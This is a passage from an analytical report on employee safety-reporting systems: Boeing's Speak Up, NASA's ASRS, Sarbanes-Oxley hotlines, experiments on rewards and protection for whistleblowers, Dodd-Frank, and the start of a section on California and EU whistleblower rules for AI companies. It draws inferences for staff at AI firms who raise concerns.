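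The FAA found a case of the pressure that protections for delegated staff were meant to prevent. An employee acting for the agency had determined that a 737 MAX did not meet the standards, but a co-worker pressed them to approve it anyway so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule. The FAA sought $3.1 million for this and other violations, and Boeing paid in full in January 2026, as Reuters reported in *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had investigated the company, thought it could easily absorb such a fine as a cost of doing business. The FAA found hundreds of quality violations between September 2023 and February 2024, mostly before Boeing changed Speak Up, so the penalty is poor evidence of whether the changes have worked.

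In November 2026 the US transport department's inspector general opened an audit of how the FAA oversees aircraft makers and their suppliers. Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026) notes that the FAA is also returning more authority to Boeing to certify its own aircraft. That will make it more important that the employees who certify the aircraft can refuse approval.

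Boeing's safety chief, Don Ruhmann, told a conference in Montreal the same month that companies relying only on dashboards and reports can become disconnected, because "the hard information surfaces first" on the factory floor. He said people will keep coming forward if they feel heard, respected and protected, which is close to the panel's finding about employees' preference for their managers. Reuters' *Boeing to stay close to factory floor for tough safety information* (2026) also notes that Boeing's commercial division had announced a 5% workforce cut the previous day. Nothing suggests that the cuts target people who raise concerns, but employees who already suspected that speaking up could affect who is furloughed first may well become more careful about raising them.

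### Recipient, penalty and feedback

| | ASRS | Speak Up |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | NASA, which does not employ most reporters | Boeing, the reporter's employer |
| Main penalty at stake | An FAA fine or suspension for the reporter's own mistake | Harm to the reporter's pay, assignments or career |
| Protection | Removal of identity and a conditional waiver | Confidentiality, and an investigator other than the direct manager |
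| Feedback to the reporter | Proof of filing, plus published alerts and lessons | Progress updates on that person's report |
| Power to fix the problem | None | Considerable |

Boeing's Speak Up gives staff better feedback than NASA's reporting system, at least since Speak Up was redesigned. A Boeing mechanic can check the status of their own report, while a pilot who writes to NASA may see the lesson in its monthly newsletter. Boeing can also stop a production line, whereas NASA has to persuade an airport or a manufacturer to act.

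ASRS has a clearer advantage over Boeing's internal channels on penalties. The FAA controls the punishment that a pilot fears and can promise in writing not to impose it. Boeing can forbid retaliation, but it can't so easily guarantee that a supervisor will remain friendly to an employee who reported a concern, or rate them fairly two years later.

NASA also argues in its paper that in internal systems, worries about legal liability can distort investigations, reporters may hold back details, and a company may be tempted to suppress embarrassing information. NASA has an interest in arguing for an independent recipient of reports, but the warning is plausible, and the United near miss shows that useful information can stay inside a company even when nobody suppresses it.

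### How much of the difference is design

The two systems mostly collect different kinds of concern, so these contrasts are weaker evidence for an independent recipient than they first appear. The FAA's waiver is useful mainly to people who have broken a rule themselves. They already know what happened, and they can admit an honest mistake without accusing anyone else. Many other ASRS reports are about things such as confusing charts and faulty equipment. Between 2014 and 2023, the largest group of alerts was about the state and maintenance of airport facilities. Hospital staff were also far more comfortable reporting faulty equipment than problems with colleagues.

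A Boeing employee who says that an aircraft isn't ready may be challenging a supervisor and threatening a delivery date and the company's income. They also need other people to agree that there is a problem. Immunity from an FAA penalty would do little for them, because they fear their employer rather than the FAA. NASA could conceal the employee's name if it received the report, but a complaint about one aircraft on one shift might still identify them, and removing those details could make the report useless to whoever had to fix the aircraft.

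The design of a reporting channel affects whether people report the same concern. The FAA and NASA offered pilots basically the same deal, but the FAA thought pilots would accept it only from NASA. Boeing let managers investigate complaints from their own staff, which deterred some people from reporting for reasons unrelated to how serious the concern was. The company could change that with a new procedure.

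Aviation also has an intermediate design, the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), in which staff report to their own company under an agreement that normally includes their union and the FAA, which offers limited immunity. Boeing has such an agreement with the machinists' union in Washington state, but the panel found that not all its sites were covered and recommended extending the programme. Comparing similar Boeing sites with and without the programme, using a survey of what staff noticed but did not report, would test the design much better than comparing airline pilots with factory workers.

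For AI companies, the closest match to an ASRS report would be an engineer's admission that they had misconfigured a test or accidentally given a model access it should not have had. An outside body could collect such reports from several companies, remove the names and warn the other companies, provided that somebody with the power to punish had agreed not to. An engineer who thinks managers are rushing a release is in a position more like the Boeing employee's. This comparison is an inference from aviation, but it suggests that a scheme could collect thousands of reports of honest mistakes and still receive very few about pressure from managers.

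## Company hotlines under US securities law

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the law that did most to spread company hotlines, requires companies listed on US stock exchanges to let employees raise accounting concerns anonymously. Boeing chose to open its Speak Up portal to safety concerns. Outside vendors now run most hotlines, and researchers have used one vendor's records to study nearly two million reports. Those records contain little about what staff told their managers in person.

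### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom ended in two of the largest bankruptcies in US history. The Act requires a listed company's audit committee, a group of independent board members who oversee its accounts, to set up procedures for receiving, keeping and dealing with complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls or auditing. The committee must also give employees a confidential, anonymous way to submit concerns about "questionable accounting or auditing matters". Stock exchanges may not list a company that fails to comply.

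When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued its rule in 2003, it explained that audit committees depend on managers for much of their information, that managers may not want to report their own questionable practices, and that employees may fear reprisals for reporting them. The SEC did not prescribe a procedure, because what suits a multinational may not suit a company with a handful of staff. Some of those who had asked for a standard procedure were consultants and vendors who sold related services. Most US companies had to comply by the end of October 2004.

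Companies also had a legal reason to open a hotline even if nobody used it. Since 1991, federal sentencing guidelines have encouraged courts to reduce the fines of companies with an effective compliance programme, and an anonymous reporting system counts towards one. The reduction can be up to 95%, according to *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018), an early version of a field study of hotlines. About half of Fortune 1000 companies already had some kind of reporting line in 1994.

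The complaint provision does not cover dangerous products. It would cover an engineer's concern about an AI model's behaviour only if the problem also affected the company's accounts. Most hotlines accept reports on any subject, but Sarbanes-Oxley does not require the audit committee to deal with non-financial ones. Rewards and legal protection for whistleblowers come from other provisions.

### From a call to a closed case

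An employee usually finds the hotline's telephone number or web address in the company's code of conduct. Outside vendors answered more than 90% of the phone lines that Soltes checked. The vendor's operator writes down the report and reads it back, or the employee fills in a web form, which often has questions about where and when the incident happened, how serious it was and who knew about it. An anonymous reporter typically gets a PIN and a password to log in and answer any questions the company posts.

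The vendor then passes the report to the company, which investigates it. Some companies send every report to the chief compliance officer or the general counsel. Others sort reports by subject, so that internal audit gets accounting concerns and human resources gets harassment complaints. An investigator closes the case as substantiated, unsubstantiated or lacking enough information.

The latest yearly report from NAVEX, the largest hotline vendor, is *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), which covers 2.37 million reports to 4,052 organisations in 2025. The median organisation took 28 days to close a case, up from 21 the year before. Among allegations with enough information to decide, the median organisation found 44% at least partly correct.

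Anonymity makes investigation harder. At the median organisation, 55% of reports were anonymous, and only 31% of anonymous reporters logged back in. For the rest, the investigator had only the original report. Organisations confirmed 50% of named reports and 34% of anonymous ones. Anonymous reporters may have weaker cases to begin with, but part of the gap probably comes from follow-up questions that went unanswered. NASA avoids this problem in its aviation reporting system by keeping the reporter's name until an analyst has had a chance to call.

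Reporters who do log back in may not learn much. Soltes notes that companies worried about privacy and lawsuits typically don't tell the reporter what they did, even when they dismissed someone. *Effective Speak-Up Arrangements* (Vandekerckhove, 2016) lists legal issues and the lack of a visible response among the barriers to responding well to concerns.

### Heavier use and fewer lawsuits

The best-known evidence for hotlines comes from Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*. NAVEX gave them data on nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed US companies. They could not see the text of any report, so they measured how actively a company used its system by how many reports it received, how much information the reports contained, and how often managers reviewed them.

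Stubben and Welch found that companies with more internal reports went on to have fewer government fines and material lawsuits, and that the amounts involved were smaller. This suggests that the number of reports doesn't mainly reflect how much is going wrong at a company.

The widely quoted effect sizes come from drafts. The two researchers summarised one draft in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, which compares companies one standard deviation apart in their use of the system. The heavier user had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* quotes slightly different one-year figures, 3.8% and 9.1%, from a 2018 version. The published abstract supports the direction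 of these results but gives no percentages, so the figures are best read as rough estimates.

These findings don't prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits. A well-run company may treat its staff decently, which makes them willing to report problems and gives them less to sue about. The draft's results fit this explanation, since companies that used their systems more tended to be older and more profitable. Among larger companies, those with weak corporate governance used their systems less. The researchers adjusted for differences of this kind, but could not do so for employees' trust in their managers, which company accounts don't record.

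Lawsuits could also affect the use of hotlines. Stubben and Welch note that managers may see a reporting system as a "digital paper trail" that opponents could obtain in court. A company that expects to be sued therefore has a reason not to advertise its hotline. Every company in the sample already had a system, so the study compares heavy use with light use and can't show what happens when a company opens its first hotline.

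Even so, the result gives boards a reason not to take a rise in reports as a sign that the company is getting worse.

### Testing the hotlines

Eugene Soltes, of Harvard Business School, investigated whether hotlines work by trying to use them. He drew a random sample of 250 companies from two indexes of large and medium-sized US firms. He rang their phone lines and followed their web links, and in 2017 he sent four different inquiries through web forms or, where there was none, by email:

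- A city council member wants to use the company's car park for his child's school, and may later vote on zoning decisions that affect the company.
- A department is holding back invoices.
- A colleague appears in a photograph of a neo-Nazi rally, holding a swastika sign.
- A manager gives a client's account to staff who drink with the client, and the writer doesn't drink for religious reasons.

He worded them as requests for advice because a company would not normally disclose the result of an investigation but might answer a question.

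*Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes 2020) reports that one-fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting and that about 10% did not respond in time. The 2018 draft counts 49 companies with an obstacle and another 19 that Soltes could not test. The most common obstacle was a link to the vendor's general website, where staff would tell the caller to ask the company for the right address. Some phone lines were disconnected and some emails bounced.

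A few supposedly anonymous lines were not anonymous. One company's line accepted messages only from identifiable company email accounts, according to its automatic reply. At another company, the employee who answered told Soltes he had the wrong number, then used caller ID to call him back and offer to take an "anonymous" report.

In the draft, Soltes counted 33 companies (13%) whose codes of conduct discouraged anonymity, often with mild wording such as "you are encouraged to identify yourself". Companies have a fair reason to prefer named reports, which are easier to investigate. But companies with more regulatory violations in the previous three years were more likely to discourage anonymity, and their staff may have the most to report.

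Companies usually answered inquiries. Of the 638 inquiries in the draft, 64 were closed without a reply or got none within two weeks. First replies took less than five days on average. This is good evidence that most hotlines are not just for show. But the answers were less consistent. The 46 companies that gave a direct answer about the car park without asking for more information split almost evenly between yes and no.

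The broken hotlines look more like the result of neglect than of deliberate obstruction. Companies whose characteristics predicted weak financial controls were less likely to have obstacles to reporting. Soltes suggests that hotlines may work well at first and then deteriorate because nobody checks them. External auditors don't normally test them, and a company that receives no reports through a broken hotline could take that as a good sign.

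The test probably makes hotlines look better than they are, because it left out smaller companies, which have fewer compliance staff. It also did not check what companies did after their first reply. A reply within five days would not have helped at the security company ADT. According to a manager there, the hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year, but nobody investigated them adequately before 2014. Over two years, more than seven calls concerned a single scheme, which cost the company over $100,000. Acting on the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

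Board members can also fail to follow up, especially on anonymous reports. An experiment with 83 experienced audit committee members suggests that they are less likely to investigate allegations against executives sufficiently when the allegations are anonymous (University of New Hampshire, *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds*, 2010). According to strategy+business, committee members who pursue such a claim energetically may put their own positions at risk. Some companies lack a working procedure, and Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk* counts 244 that have told the SEC since 2008 that a missing or inadequate whistleblower policy or hotline was a material weakness.

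### What arrives on the hotline

Congress intended company hotlines to collect reports of accounting fraud, but employees mostly use them to complain about how others treat them at work. English health workers use their Freedom to Speak Up guardians in much the same way.

| Subject | Stubben and Welch, listed US companies | NAVEX, all clients, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel matters and workplace conduct | 54.9% | 47.8% |
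| Business integrity | 15.7% | 34.5% |
| Misuse of company assets | 11.8% | 3.8% |
| Health, safety and environment | 8.1% | 7.2% |
| Accounting and auditing | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| Other or unclassified | 8.7% | 4.4% |

The columns cover different organisations, so they don't show a trend. For example, NAVEX's clients include many healthcare providers, and it counts complaints about patient care under business integrity.

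Hotline tips on rare subjects can still have serious consequences. The D&O Diary's *An Important and Enduring SOX Legacy* (2025) describes a tip at the chemical company Chemours. It led to the departure of the chief executive and chief financial officer and to investigations by the SEC and the Justice Department. The company said its own review had found no material misstatements.

Product quality and safety is probably the closest category to a concern about an AI model, and it made up 0.69% of reports in 2025. The median organisation received 1.65 reports per 100 employees. At those rates, a company with 5,000 staff would get about 80 reports a year, and one about product safety roughly every two years. An AI company's staff would no doubt send a different mix, but the people who run an ordinary hotline have little practice handling reports of technical dangers.

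The first risk is that the operator won't record the concern properly. Soltes had planned to submit his inquiries by telephone as well, but gave up partly because operators varied so much in how well they recorded them. Those inquiries were about simple matters such as invoices and car parks. An operator at an outside vendor would find it much harder to summarise why a model's test scores look suspicious, and might leave out the detail that mattered.

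A hotline report may go to the wrong department. In Soltes's test, two companies, which were exceptions, referred the question about invoices to human resources, as if it were a disagreement between an employee and a supervisor. A researcher who thinks a manager is rushing a safety test does disagree with a supervisor, so an investigator without technical training could easily treat the complaint as a personnel matter. An AI company could reduce this risk by sending such reports straight to someone who understands the tests and does not work for the manager concerned. These points about AI companies are inferences from ordinary companies.

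Investigations seem to confirm most technical reports. Organisations confirmed 69% of the product quality and safety allegations they decided in 2025, compared with 32% of those about discrimination. Product reports were also less often anonymous (18%, against 40% for discrimination), which fits the finding from the three teaching hospitals that people are more comfortable reporting problems with equipment than problems with colleagues. Product allegations may be easier to confirm because product faults leave physical evidence. An AI model's behaviour might not leave such evidence, so concerns about it could be harder to confirm than these figures suggest.

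### Whether hotlines replace conversations

Stubben and Welch raise the possibility of crowding out at the start of their paper, where they write that managers may fear anonymous reports will "replace in-person discussions". They had no data on those discussions, so they could not test whether this happens. Soltes did not study them either. Studies that count what staff told their managers before and after a company opened a hotline are hard to find, including from 2025 and 2026.

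The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is about fraud. Research cited by strategy+business found that the share of frauds detected by whistleblowing fell from 21% to 16% after Sarbanes-Oxley introduced the anonymous channels. This is some evidence against the expectation that hotlines would bring out more fraud, but the share would also fall if auditors or regulators started catching more. The figure also doesn't separate hotline reports from concerns raised directly with a manager.

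In 2025, NAVEX clients that log only phone and web reports recorded a median of 1.06 reports per 100 employees, compared with 2.36 for clients that also log emails, letters and open-door conversations. If the two groups are otherwise similar, more than half of the concerns that the second group records arrive outside the hotline. But the groups may well differ, since a company that logs conversations probably also encourages them.

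Reports that arrived by these other routes, mostly in person, were also the most likely to be confirmed, at a median rate of 60%, compared with 39% for web reports and 33% for phone reports. Face-to-face conversations may produce better information because managers can ask questions immediately. Managers may also write up only the concerns they already believe, which would raise the rate even if the conversations were no more reliable. In that case, vague worries would be missing from these records too.

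The introduction of Sarbanes-Oxley offered a chance to measure crowding out directly. Small and foreign companies had until July 2005 to comply, nine months or more after most US companies. Surveys of staff in both groups during 2004 and 2005 could have shown whether people spoke to their managers less once an anonymous hotline opened. The comparison would have been imperfect, because many large companies already had hotlines, but it would have provided evidence on crowding out that millions of hotline records do not.

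## Legal rewards, duties and protection for whistleblowers

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act made companies open a channel for accounting concerns, but a channel alone does little to change what people gain or lose by using it. The main ways the law can change this are to pay people who report, require them to report, or forbid employers to retaliate. Bigus and Momsen (2023), in *Whistleblowing*, find considerable differences between the United States and Europe on both rewards and protection.

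A reward or a legal duty could also weaken a person's own reasons for speaking up, so a law meant to encourage reporting could leave some concerns unreported.

### How payment can weaken a moral motive

Psychologists call a motive *intrinsic* if it comes from within the person, such as a sense of duty, and *extrinsic* if it comes from an outside reward or command. Feldman (2011), in *The Complexity of Disentangling Intrinsic and Extrinsic Compliance Motivations*, reviews evidence that extrinsic motives can weaken intrinsic ones. In the best-known example, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had day-care centres fine parents for collecting their children late, and more parents then came late. The parents may have come to see the fine as the price of being late, and no longer thought lateness was wrong. Richard Titmuss had argued much earlier that paying blood donors could reduce donations, because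 giving blood would come to feel like selling it.

There are two main psychological explanations for why rewards can reduce motivation. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan proposed that a reward harms motivation when people feel that it controls them, and can help when they take it as recognition that they did something well. The other explanation is that people infer their motives partly from their circumstances, so someone paid for a good deed may conclude that they did it for the money.

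Feldman also explains why these findings may not fully apply to whistleblowing. Most of the original studies measured how interesting people found a task, which is different from a moral duty. They also tended to study what people did after a reward was withdrawn, whereas a whistleblower law normally stays in force. Intermediate payments seem to crowd out other motives more often than small or large ones. A company that offers staff a modest bonus for reporting may therefore run a greater risk of this than a government that offers millions, though nobody has tested that comparison directly.

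### Experiments with paying reporters

Feldman and Lobel (2010), in *The Incentives Matrix*, ran experimental surveys with a representative panel of more than 2,000 employees. They compared rewards, protection, a duty to report and liability for failing to report. Which worked best depended on how wrong people thought the act was. Where people already felt a strong moral obligation to report, money was less necessary, and in some cases offering it reduced reporting. Because the surveys asked people what they would do, they may overstate how many would actually report.

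In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) had 471 participants at a Californian university make decisions with real money. They formed "firms" of one manager and two employees, who first did team tasks to build some loyalty. The manager could then break a rule, which earned the firm money that employees shared in but cost each of six "members of the public" a small sum. Each employee decided in advance whether to report the manager if this happened. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7.

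The researchers varied three things. Some employees could collect a $5 reward, which more than covered the cost of reporting. Some knew that the public could send them a smiling or frowning face. In some sessions, but not others, the public knew that the manager's misconduct cost it money. The table gives the share of employees who chose to report.

| | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Public unaware of its losses, no messages | 19% | 59% |
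| Public unaware of its losses, messages allowed | 9% | 40% |
| Public aware of its losses, no messages | 23% | 21% |
| Public aware of its losses, messages allowed | 18% | 57% |

Financial rewards greatly increased reporting in three of the four settings. Contrary to their suspicion, Butler and colleagues found no sign that people expected the public to see a paid whistleblower as a greedy snitch. When the public knew about its losses, 62.5% of its members sent a smile to a paid whistleblower and 38.9% to an unpaid one, although the gap could be due to chance.

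The exception is the third row, where the reward made no difference. The researchers suggest that employees may have felt a stronger moral reason to report when the public knew about the harm, and that the money displaced it. That would fit what Feldman and Lobel found, but the researchers guessed this after seeing the result. Employees knew about the harm in every setting. Without a reward or messages, they reported only slightly more often when the public also knew (23%, against 19%), which is weak support for a stronger moral motive. Each figure is based on only 20 to 34 people.

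Other experiments are less favourable to rewards. *Hijacking the Moral Imperative* reports that in certain contexts, reporting was lower with an incentive programme than without one. The participants, who included auditors and accountants, read a description of a fraud. ASIS International's *Whistleblowing Money v. Motivation* (2018) explains the concern that once people think of reporting as something done for a reward, they may see less reason to report a fraud too small to earn one.

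An experiment at the Afghan Ministry of Education, described in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, came closest to a real workplace. Employees could confidentially report absent colleagues, and a randomly chosen group was offered money to do so. Among employees who had seen examples of the penalties an absent colleague might face, 15% of those not offered money reported somebody. The share was lower among those offered money, apparently because people disliked being paid to harm a colleague.

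Evidence from actual fraud cases, however, suggests that rewards encourage reporting. The US False Claims Act lets people who expose fraud against the government collect up to 30% of the money recovered. Butler and colleagues cite research on large American companies in which employees exposed 41% of frauds in industries where the Act could apply, and 14% in other industries. The two groups of industries also differ in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

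Differences in circumstances partly explain why these results seem to conflict. Rewards work well when reporting without one would mean a personal loss for the sake of strangers. They can fail when people already want to report, when the case may not qualify, or when the money feels like a bounty on a colleague. Someone at an AI company who thinks a release is dangerous probably already has a strong moral motive, so a small payment might add little. This is an inference from results on people reporting fraud and absenteeism.

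### Obliging people to report

Researchers have studied duties less than rewards. In a laboratory experiment described in *Whistleblowing* (Schmolke and Utikal, 2016), fines for insiders who kept quiet, rewards and simple commands all made people more likely to report misconduct to an authority. The effect of commands is the most interesting because they require no payment and don't suggest greed. A duty may also make a report easier to defend to angry colleagues than a reward would, because the person can say they had to make it.

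A duty to report works only if people recognise that there is something to report. It would have had little effect on the engineers at NASA's contractor who had come to regard damaged seals as normal. A penalty for silence could also discourage people who hesitate from reporting later. Someone who has said nothing for a week would have to admit to a breach in order to report the problem, and may prefer never to admit that they knew. The experiment did not test this.

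### Protection and false reports

The main drawback of protecting whistleblowers from retaliation is that an employee who expects to lose their job for other reasons might make a false report to become harder to dismiss.

*Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) describes an experiment with 600 people, nearly all students at the University of Hamburg. In each of 30 rounds, an employer chose whether to break a rule that protected a third party. An employee then decided whether to send a report to a prosecutor, who could pay for an investigation without knowing whether the report was true. Finally, the employer could dismiss the employee. Half the employees were unproductive, and employers would earn more by replacing those employees.

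Without protection, employers dismissed about 30% of the productive employees who had reported them and 1% of those who had not, even though dismissing a productive employee cost them money. In another version of the game, employers could not dismiss anyone who sent a report. The table shows how often employees sent one.

| | No protection | Protection for any report |
|---|---|---|
| Productive employee, rule broken | 64% | 89% |
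| Unproductive employee, rule broken | 76% | 97% |
| Productive employee, rule not broken | 14% | 38% |
| Unproductive employee, rule not broken | 23% | 81% |

Protecting whistleblowers led to more true reports and many more false ones. The share of reports that were true fell from 71% to 58%, and prosecutors became more sceptical, investigating 65% of reports with protection compared with 93% without it. Employers did not break the rule any less often.

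The averages help to explain why. Without protection, a prosecutor would investigate an employer who broke the rule and had a productive employee in about 66% of cases (0.64 × 0.93, plus 0.36 × 0.19 for investigations that began without a report). With protection, the figure falls to about 60% (0.89 × 0.65, plus 0.11 × 0.18). Employees reported more often, but the employer was slightly less likely to be investigated. A busy safety hotline has the same problem, because more reports help only if the recipient still takes each one seriously.

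Mechtenberg and colleagues also tried protecting only employees whose reports an investigation had confirmed. This led to far fewer false reports and less misconduct than protecting everyone who reported. Employees still reported real misconduct more often than they did without protection.

Applying that standard for protection to safety concerns would be a mistake. Employees in the game knew for certain whether the employer had broken the rule, but an engineer with a puzzling test result does not, and would lose protection for an honest mistake. US law usually requires a reasonable belief, partly so that people can come forward without conclusive proof.

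The game also made false reports unusually attractive. Half the employees were almost certain to be fired, a false report carried no penalty, and the prosecutor could not tell a detailed report from a flimsy one. The experiment shows how false reports can weaken a system, but not how common they are. Official figures don't show this either. US labour officials decided 27,921 whistleblower cases between 2006 and 2016 and dismissed 56% of them, but a complaint can fail for lack of proof, and a failed retaliation complaint does not mean that the original concern was false.

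### From the laboratory to a career

In laboratory experiments, unlike in field data, researchers can see the misconduct nobody reported. This lets them measure people's willingness to report separately from the amount of wrongdoing, whereas a count of hotline reports combines the two.

The stakes in these experiments were tiny, however. A dismissed employee in the Hamburg game lost a wage worth about €2.70, and only if the computer later picked that round for payment. In the next round, the employee had a new employer who knew nothing about the previous round. A real whistleblower may lose a salary, a visa, professional references and friends. In the Californian experiment, employees stated in advance what they would do, a report took effect in only three of 103 firms, and colleagues could not react. It is therefore reasonable to trust the direction of these results more than their size.

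In both experiments, the employee can only report formally or stay silent, not talk to the boss, so ordinary conversation can't be crowded out. Mechtenberg and colleagues acknowledge that studying internal channels would need a richer design. The experiments test whether an incentive weakens the motive to report, but not whether it moves reports from inside a company to outside it.

### Dodd-Frank and *Digital Realty v. Somers*

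The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 both rewards and protects whistleblowers. If a tip leads the SEC to impose more than $1 million in sanctions, the whistleblower can receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected. By the end of its 2023 financial year, the SEC had awarded more than $1.9 billion to 397 people, an average of nearly $5 million each. Most people who send tips receive nothing, since the SEC received over 18,000 tips in that year alone.

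The programme covers violations of securities law, so a report about a dangerous AI model would qualify only if the company had also broken that law, for example by misleading investors about the danger.

Companies feared that such large awards would tempt staff to bypass internal channels, and the SEC wrote rules to reduce that temptation. If someone reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats their report as if it had received it on the date of the internal report. The SEC can also increase an award if the person used the company's own reporting system, and reduce it if they interfered with that system.

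Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation, however, does not protect staff who report only internally. The property company Digital Realty dismissed Paul Somers, a vice-president, after he complained to senior managers about suspected securities violations. He had not told the SEC. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he could not sue under the ban, because the Act defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information to the SEC. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists the ruling among the things AI staff should understand before they report a concern internally.

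Sarbanes-Oxley also bans retaliation, and it covers people who, like Somers, report only to their employer. But they must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days. Dodd-Frank lets people sue directly in federal court, generally gives them at least six years to do so, and offers double the wages they lost.

Suppose two employees discover the same false statement to investors, and the company dismisses both after they report it to the same manager. The first employee told only the manager and has only a Sarbanes-Oxley claim. The second sent the SEC a written tip before telling the manager, so they can use Dodd-Frank as well, even if the manager never knew about the tip.

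The ruling therefore gives people a reason to tell the SEC first, but not to keep the matter from their employer. However, someone who has hired a lawyer and written to a regulator is likely to be more guarded with their manager. A person with only a vague worry has nothing to send the SEC, so they either risk an unprotected conversation or say nothing.

### Whether people went outside first

In a model by Iwasaki (2025), increasing the reward for external reports at first makes internal reporting more likely. Beyond some point, further increases make it less likely, until nobody reports internally. One plausible reason for the initial rise is that a company listens more carefully to its staff when they could report externally instead. Only data could show whether rewards in the United States are past the point where internal reporting starts to fall.

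*Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards* describes a survey that gave people hypothetical cases and separately measured how much they cared about others. It concludes that people with strong concern for others respond to rewards for external reports while remaining committed to reporting internally. This is mildly reassuring, but the article argues for a reward programme, and its evidence is again about what people say they would do.

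Tips to the SEC rose from about 4,000 a year in the mid-2010s to more than 18,000 in 2023. The Supreme Court's ruling may have led more people to report to the SEC instead of internally, or more people may have heard about multi-million-dollar awards. The total also includes tips from investors and others who never had an internal channel.

The most quoted evidence is that about three quarters of successful SEC whistleblowers had reported internally first. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) puts the figure at 75% of successful cases in 2021, and AIWI expects the share in AI to be at least as high. The SEC figure is good evidence that the prospect of a reward did not stop most of these people from telling their employer.

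The 75% figure is weak evidence about the effect of *Digital Realty*, though. Investigations and award decisions often take years, so many people who received awards in 2021 would have made their first report before the ruling. The figure also leaves out employees whose tips did not lead to an award and those whose employer fixed the problem, since they had no reason to go to the SEC. The share of all concerned employees who start internally could be much higher than 75%. A proper test would cover all employee tips and compare the share of senders who had already told their company before and after February 2018.

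### The 90% retaliation figure

Another statistic seems to show that internal reporting is dangerous. AIWI cites research by the whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn and others, in which internal reporters accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. AIWI's article on Anthropic's policy instead gives 95% and attributes the figure to cases documented by the SEC. Whistleblower Network News' *International Criticism of Whistleblower Rewards Shown to be Unsubstantiated* gives over 90% for internal reporters and only 5% for external ones. Internal reporters make up the vast majority in all three versions, but the figures don't seem to come from one well-defined set of cases.

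Even if the figure is accurate, it does not measure the risk of reporting internally. If most reporters are internal, most retaliation will involve them even when reporting internally is no riskier than reporting externally.

If 100 of 1,000 people who report a concern suffer retaliation, the 90% figure implies that 90 of those 100 started internally and ten started outside. The risk of retaliation in each group depends on how many of the 1,000 started internally.

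| Share of all reporters who started internally | Risk for internal reporters | Risk for external reporters |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90 of 750 = 12% | 10 of 250 = 4% |
| 90% | 90 of 900 = 10% | 10 of 100 = 10% |
| 97% | 90 of 970 = 9% | 10 of 30 = 33% |

The same 90% is compatible with internal reporting being three times as risky, equally risky, or less than a third as risky. In general, if *r* is the internal share of retaliation cases and *s* is the internal share of all reporters, the internal risk divided by the external risk is

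[*r* / (1 − *r*)] ÷ [*s* / (1 − *s*)].

The two risks are equal when *s* equals *r*, so using the 90% figure as a warning requires evidence that fewer than 90% of reporters start internally.

The SEC's 75% is a poor estimate of *s* because it describes only people who reported to the SEC and won an award, and most people with a concern at work never contact a regulator. Company hotlines alone receive millions of reports a year. Most of these have nothing to do with securities law, but they suggest that the internal share of all reports is very high. Using 75% would make internal reporting look three times as dangerous as external reporting, but with a high enough share, the calculation would make external reporting look more dangerous.

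That conclusion would also be premature. Some people report externally because their employer has already punished them for reporting internally, so they should count as internal reporters even if a lawyer's files list them as external. An employer also can't easily punish someone for a confidential tip it doesn't know about, so external reporting may really be safer for some people. Court cases miss milder penalties, such as dull assignments and coldness from colleagues. Earlier field studies cited by Mechtenberg and colleagues found retaliation rates from 6% to 38%, so even the overall risk is uncertain.

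The National Whistleblower Center, which Kohn leads, advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, particularly when a company's lawyers handle the reports. The 90% figure is a weak basis for that advice. The gap in Dodd-Frank's protection is a much better reason to see a lawyer early, at least for someone with evidence of securities fraud. But an engineer who followed the advice when a test result merely looked odd would not mention it to the people who could quickly check it.

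## Laws on reporting risks from advanced AI

Most whistleblower law covers reports of offences, but an AI researcher may think a model is dangerous without suspecting anyone of an offence. California and the European Union now have rules that specifically cover reports about AI. California's law, in force since January 2026, protects a limited group of employees who report a catastrophic danger, even if nobody has broken a law. The EU rules, which have explicitly covered AI since August 2026, protect almost anyone who works with an AI company, but only when they report breaches of EU law.

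### Dangerous but lawful conduct

California's general whistleblower statute forbids employers in every industry to retaliate against employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. Employees can report to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate. But the statute does not protect contractors, or employees who report a serious public danger that violates no law, as the legal research group LawAI explains in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

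AI companies can easily create dangers that break no law, because their safety policies began as voluntary promises. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy's protocol. This is clearly risky, but it may not violate any existing law, in which case a statute like California's would not protect an employee who reported it.

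Some states had already dealt with this problem. New York's general whistleblower law also protects employees who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety".

### Arguments for wide and narrow coverage

Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a stricter AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. Bommasani and Singer led the writing of the group's report, which takes no position on particular bills but sets out three choices for a whistleblower law.

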